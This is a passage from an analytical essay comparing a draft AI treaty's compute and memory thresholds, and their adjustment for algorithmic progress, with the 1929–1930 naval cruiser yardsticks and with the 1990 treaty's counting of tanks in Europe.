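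The draft has a second test, for memory. A group of chips exceeds the limit if it has more memory than sixteen H100s, which have 1,280 gigabytes between them. By TPP alone, somebody could keep 106 H20s together without monitoring, but the memory test reduces this to 13 because each H20 has 96 gigabytes. Scher and colleagues included the test to stop developers from spreading a prohibited training run over many small groups of chips. Having separate tests avoids the need to decide how much memory is worth in units of speed, much as the London treaty had separate rules for displacement and gun calibre.

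The draft counts 8-bit operations in two different ways. TPP gives them half the weight of 16-bit operations, but the training limits count them in full, so a developer cannot fit more operations under the ceiling by using shorter numbers. The stricter rule makes sense for a safety limit, but it also shows that the right weight depends on what the drafters want to prevent.

Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can confidently predict that before training it. They count operations instead because the number is "relatively easy to define and measure." The delegates at Washington had chosen plain tonnage over fighting value for much the same reason.

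Gupta and Reddie doubt that computing power is a good enough substitute. They point out that Chinese companies trained leading models, including DeepSeek-R1, on chips that complied with American export rules. They also describe small military models in Ukraine that run on processors about one-fourteenth as powerful as an H200. These examples count more against controls on military AI in general than against the draft treaty, which is about the largest general-purpose models. Training DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, so the draft's limit would have prohibited it whichever chips the company used.

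### Why computation gains value with time

The yardstick's age factor reduced a cruiser's value a little every year. A weighted limit on computing power would need to count each operation for more every year, because researchers keep finding algorithms that achieve the same result with fewer operations. Scher and colleagues use a historical estimate that the operations needed to reach a given level of ability fall by a factor of three each year. Other recent estimates put the yearly factor as high as about 60. Part of the difference may come from what researchers measure, since it is usually easier to match an ability that some model already has than to reach a new one.

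After t years at a yearly rate of r, a ceiling of C operations allows as much as C × rᵗ operations would have allowed at the start. To keep the same limit on ability, negotiators would have to divide the ceiling by rᵗ. The table applies this to a ceiling of 10²⁴ operations after two years. The last column gives the time that sixteen H100s running at peak speed would need to reach the reduced ceiling.

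| Yearly rate | What 10²⁴ operations are worth after two years | Ceiling that would keep ability constant | Time on sixteen H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 × 10²³ | 81 days |
| 10 | 10²⁶ | 10²² | 7 days |
| 60 | 3.6 × 10²⁷ | 2.8 × 10²⁰ | 5 hours |

At the lowest rate, the draft's ceiling would be loose after two years but still useful. At the highest rate, the reduced ceiling would be far below the level at which the draft requires any monitoring, and a group with too few chips to require declaration could reach it in an afternoon. The number of chips allowed in an unmonitored group would also have to fall. Dividing sixteen H100s by 3,600 leaves less than a two-hundredth of one H100, roughly the speed of an ordinary laptop's graphics processor.

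In 1929 Jones and the General Board differed by 4 per cent over the value of a two-year-old cruiser, whereas the lowest and highest rates of algorithmic progress differ by a factor of 400 over two years. The progress is also uneven. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, reduced the operations needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own, which is about two years' progress at their rate. A formula with a fixed yearly adjustment would have been wrong both before and after the transformer appeared.

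The draft would restrict research on algorithms instead of adjusting for it. If research stopped, r would stay close to 1 and the ceiling would keep its meaning. Some progress would probably continue anyway, so the draft also lets the head of its technical body lower a threshold immediately in an emergency. The change lapses after thirty days unless the Executive Council approves it, and the council would at first consist of the United States and China, each with a veto. If they disagreed about the rate of progress, the older, looser threshold would return.

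Algorithms are easier to adjust for than age in one respect. An age factor helped one navy at the expense of the other, but a published algorithm makes every country's chips more useful, so adjusting for it changes how strict the ceiling is without changing how countries compare. This no longer holds if one country keeps a better algorithm secret, because its rivals could not know what adjustment to ask for.

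### Where the analogy with cruisers holds

Chips are easier to compare than cruisers because an engineer can run the same job on two chips and time it. American officers in 1930 could not even agree on how fast a cruiser's guns would fire. The American rule of January 2026 already requires an independent laboratory to check samples from each shipment for processing performance, memory bandwidth, memory capacity and connection speed. A dispute like the one between Jones and Van Keuren over the two guns would not last long if both sides could measure performance.

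But the result depends on what the chip is used for. Training a large model from scratch mostly needs fast arithmetic. When a finished model writes text, it usually has to read most of its stored values from memory for every few letters it produces, so memory bandwidth often limits its speed. The next table compares three other chips with the H100 on three measures, using the manufacturers' figures.

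| Chip | By processing performance | By memory bandwidth | By memory capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| H200 | 1.00 | 1.43 | 1.76 |
| MI325X | 1.32 | 1.79 | 3.20 |
| H20 | 0.15 | 1.19 | 1.20 |

An H20 could therefore count as anything from 0.15 to 1.2 H100s, a range of eight to one. The officers' estimates of how much shell a six-inch gun fired compared with an eight-inch gun ranged only from 0.4 to 1.2. Scher and colleagues argue that memory matters less than operations per second in AI training. That is reasonable for training from scratch, but developers now also train models by having them write many attempts at a problem and rewarding the good ones, which requires generating a lot of text.

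Governments would know which chips they owned when they chose among these measures. Suppose one country has 100,000 H100s and another has 20,000 H100s and 200,000 H20s. The second country has about 50,000 H100-equivalents by processing performance, half as many as the first, but about 259,000 by memory bandwidth, more than two and a half times as many. If the two were negotiating equal totals, the second would want to count by processing performance and the first by bandwidth. Laboratory tests would not settle the disagreement, because both measurements are correct. Each country would gain by underrating its own chips, as Britain and the United States would have gained by underrating their own types of cruiser.

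The November 2026 rule already makes a judgement of this kind. It exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose what to show users of shops and social media, on the grounds that they do not pose the same threat. A chip therefore counts in full when it trains a language model but not at all when it recommends products. The press had expected a similar discount for patrol cruisers in 1929. Inspectors could identify a patrol cruiser by looking at it, but to find out what a chip is doing they would need access to the data centre or to records of the chip's work.

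Adding up chips is also difficult because what they can do together depends on how they are connected. Sixteen chips with fast connections can train a model that sixteen separate chips could not train in any reasonable time, although the separate chips can answer users' questions just as well. Cruisers that fought together differed in a similar way from cruisers that patrolled alone. The draft treaty addresses this by defining a group of chips partly by the speed of the connections between them, and the November rule does so by adding up linked data centres. A country could still keep many small groups of chips within the rules and connect them once it decided to leave the treaty, as Japan put larger guns on the *Mogami* class. The draft forbids combining chips in this way, but enforcing the ban would depend on detecting violations.

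Gupta and Reddie find that thresholds also change for reasons unrelated to measurement. In their account, American officials never settled what harm they wanted to prevent, so arguments over chip limits turned into bargaining over industry and diplomacy. Their examples are the end of the Diffusion Rule and the decision to allow H200 sales to China. MacDonald and Stimson similarly accepted the word "parity" in 1929 before they agreed on what it meant.

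The analogy is weakest for a limit that applies equally to everyone. The yardstick tested whether two fleets were equal, whereas the draft treaty sets the same maximum for every training run and does not try to equalize American and Chinese computing power. It uses H100-equivalents only to decide which chips need monitoring, so a poor weight would lead to too much or too little inspection but would not give one country a larger allowance than another. Governments would face a problem much closer to that of 1929 if they tried to agree on equal or proportional national totals of computing power.

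### Tanks in Europe

Negotiators of a later arms treaty faced a similar choice between weighting and counting. In the 1970s and 1980s American analysts compared the armies of NATO and the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, in armoured division equivalents. They scored each weapon in a division against a standard weapon of its type, multiplied the score by a weight for that type, added up the weighted scores and divided the total by that of an American armoured division. This yardstick for armies combined tanks, artillery and infantry weapons in a single number.

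The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, which both alliances signed in November 1990, used no such scores. It allowed each alliance 20,000 tanks, 30,000 other armoured combat vehicles, 20,000 artillery pieces, 6,800 combat aircraft and 2,000 attack helicopters. It defined a battle tank as a tracked or wheeled armoured vehicle of at least 16.5 tonnes with a gun of at least 75 millimetres. Each tank counted equally, so a Soviet T-55 from the 1950s used as much of the allowance as a new American M1.

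This is probably because the scores suited analysts on one side, who could revise any weight they disagreed with, while the treaty needed numbers that both alliances would accept and that inspectors could check by walking through a depot. The London treaty of 1930 had similarly counted old and new cruisers ton for ton and set a fixed exchange rate for only three American ships.

Unweighted counting encouraged armies to keep their best equipment. NATO members whose modern tanks exceeded their limits gave some to allies such as Greece and Turkey, which then destroyed older tanks of their own, so the alliance met its limit while the average quality of its tanks rose.

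The same method would work less well for chips because they improve much faster than tanks. A tank could stay useful for thirty years, but the B200 reached customers about two years after the H100 and has 2.3 times its processing performance. A country that replaced 100,000 H100s with 100,000 B200s would more than double its computing power without exceeding a limit on the number of chips. A separate limit for each generation of chip would reduce this problem, but negotiators would have to agree on a new one every year or two.
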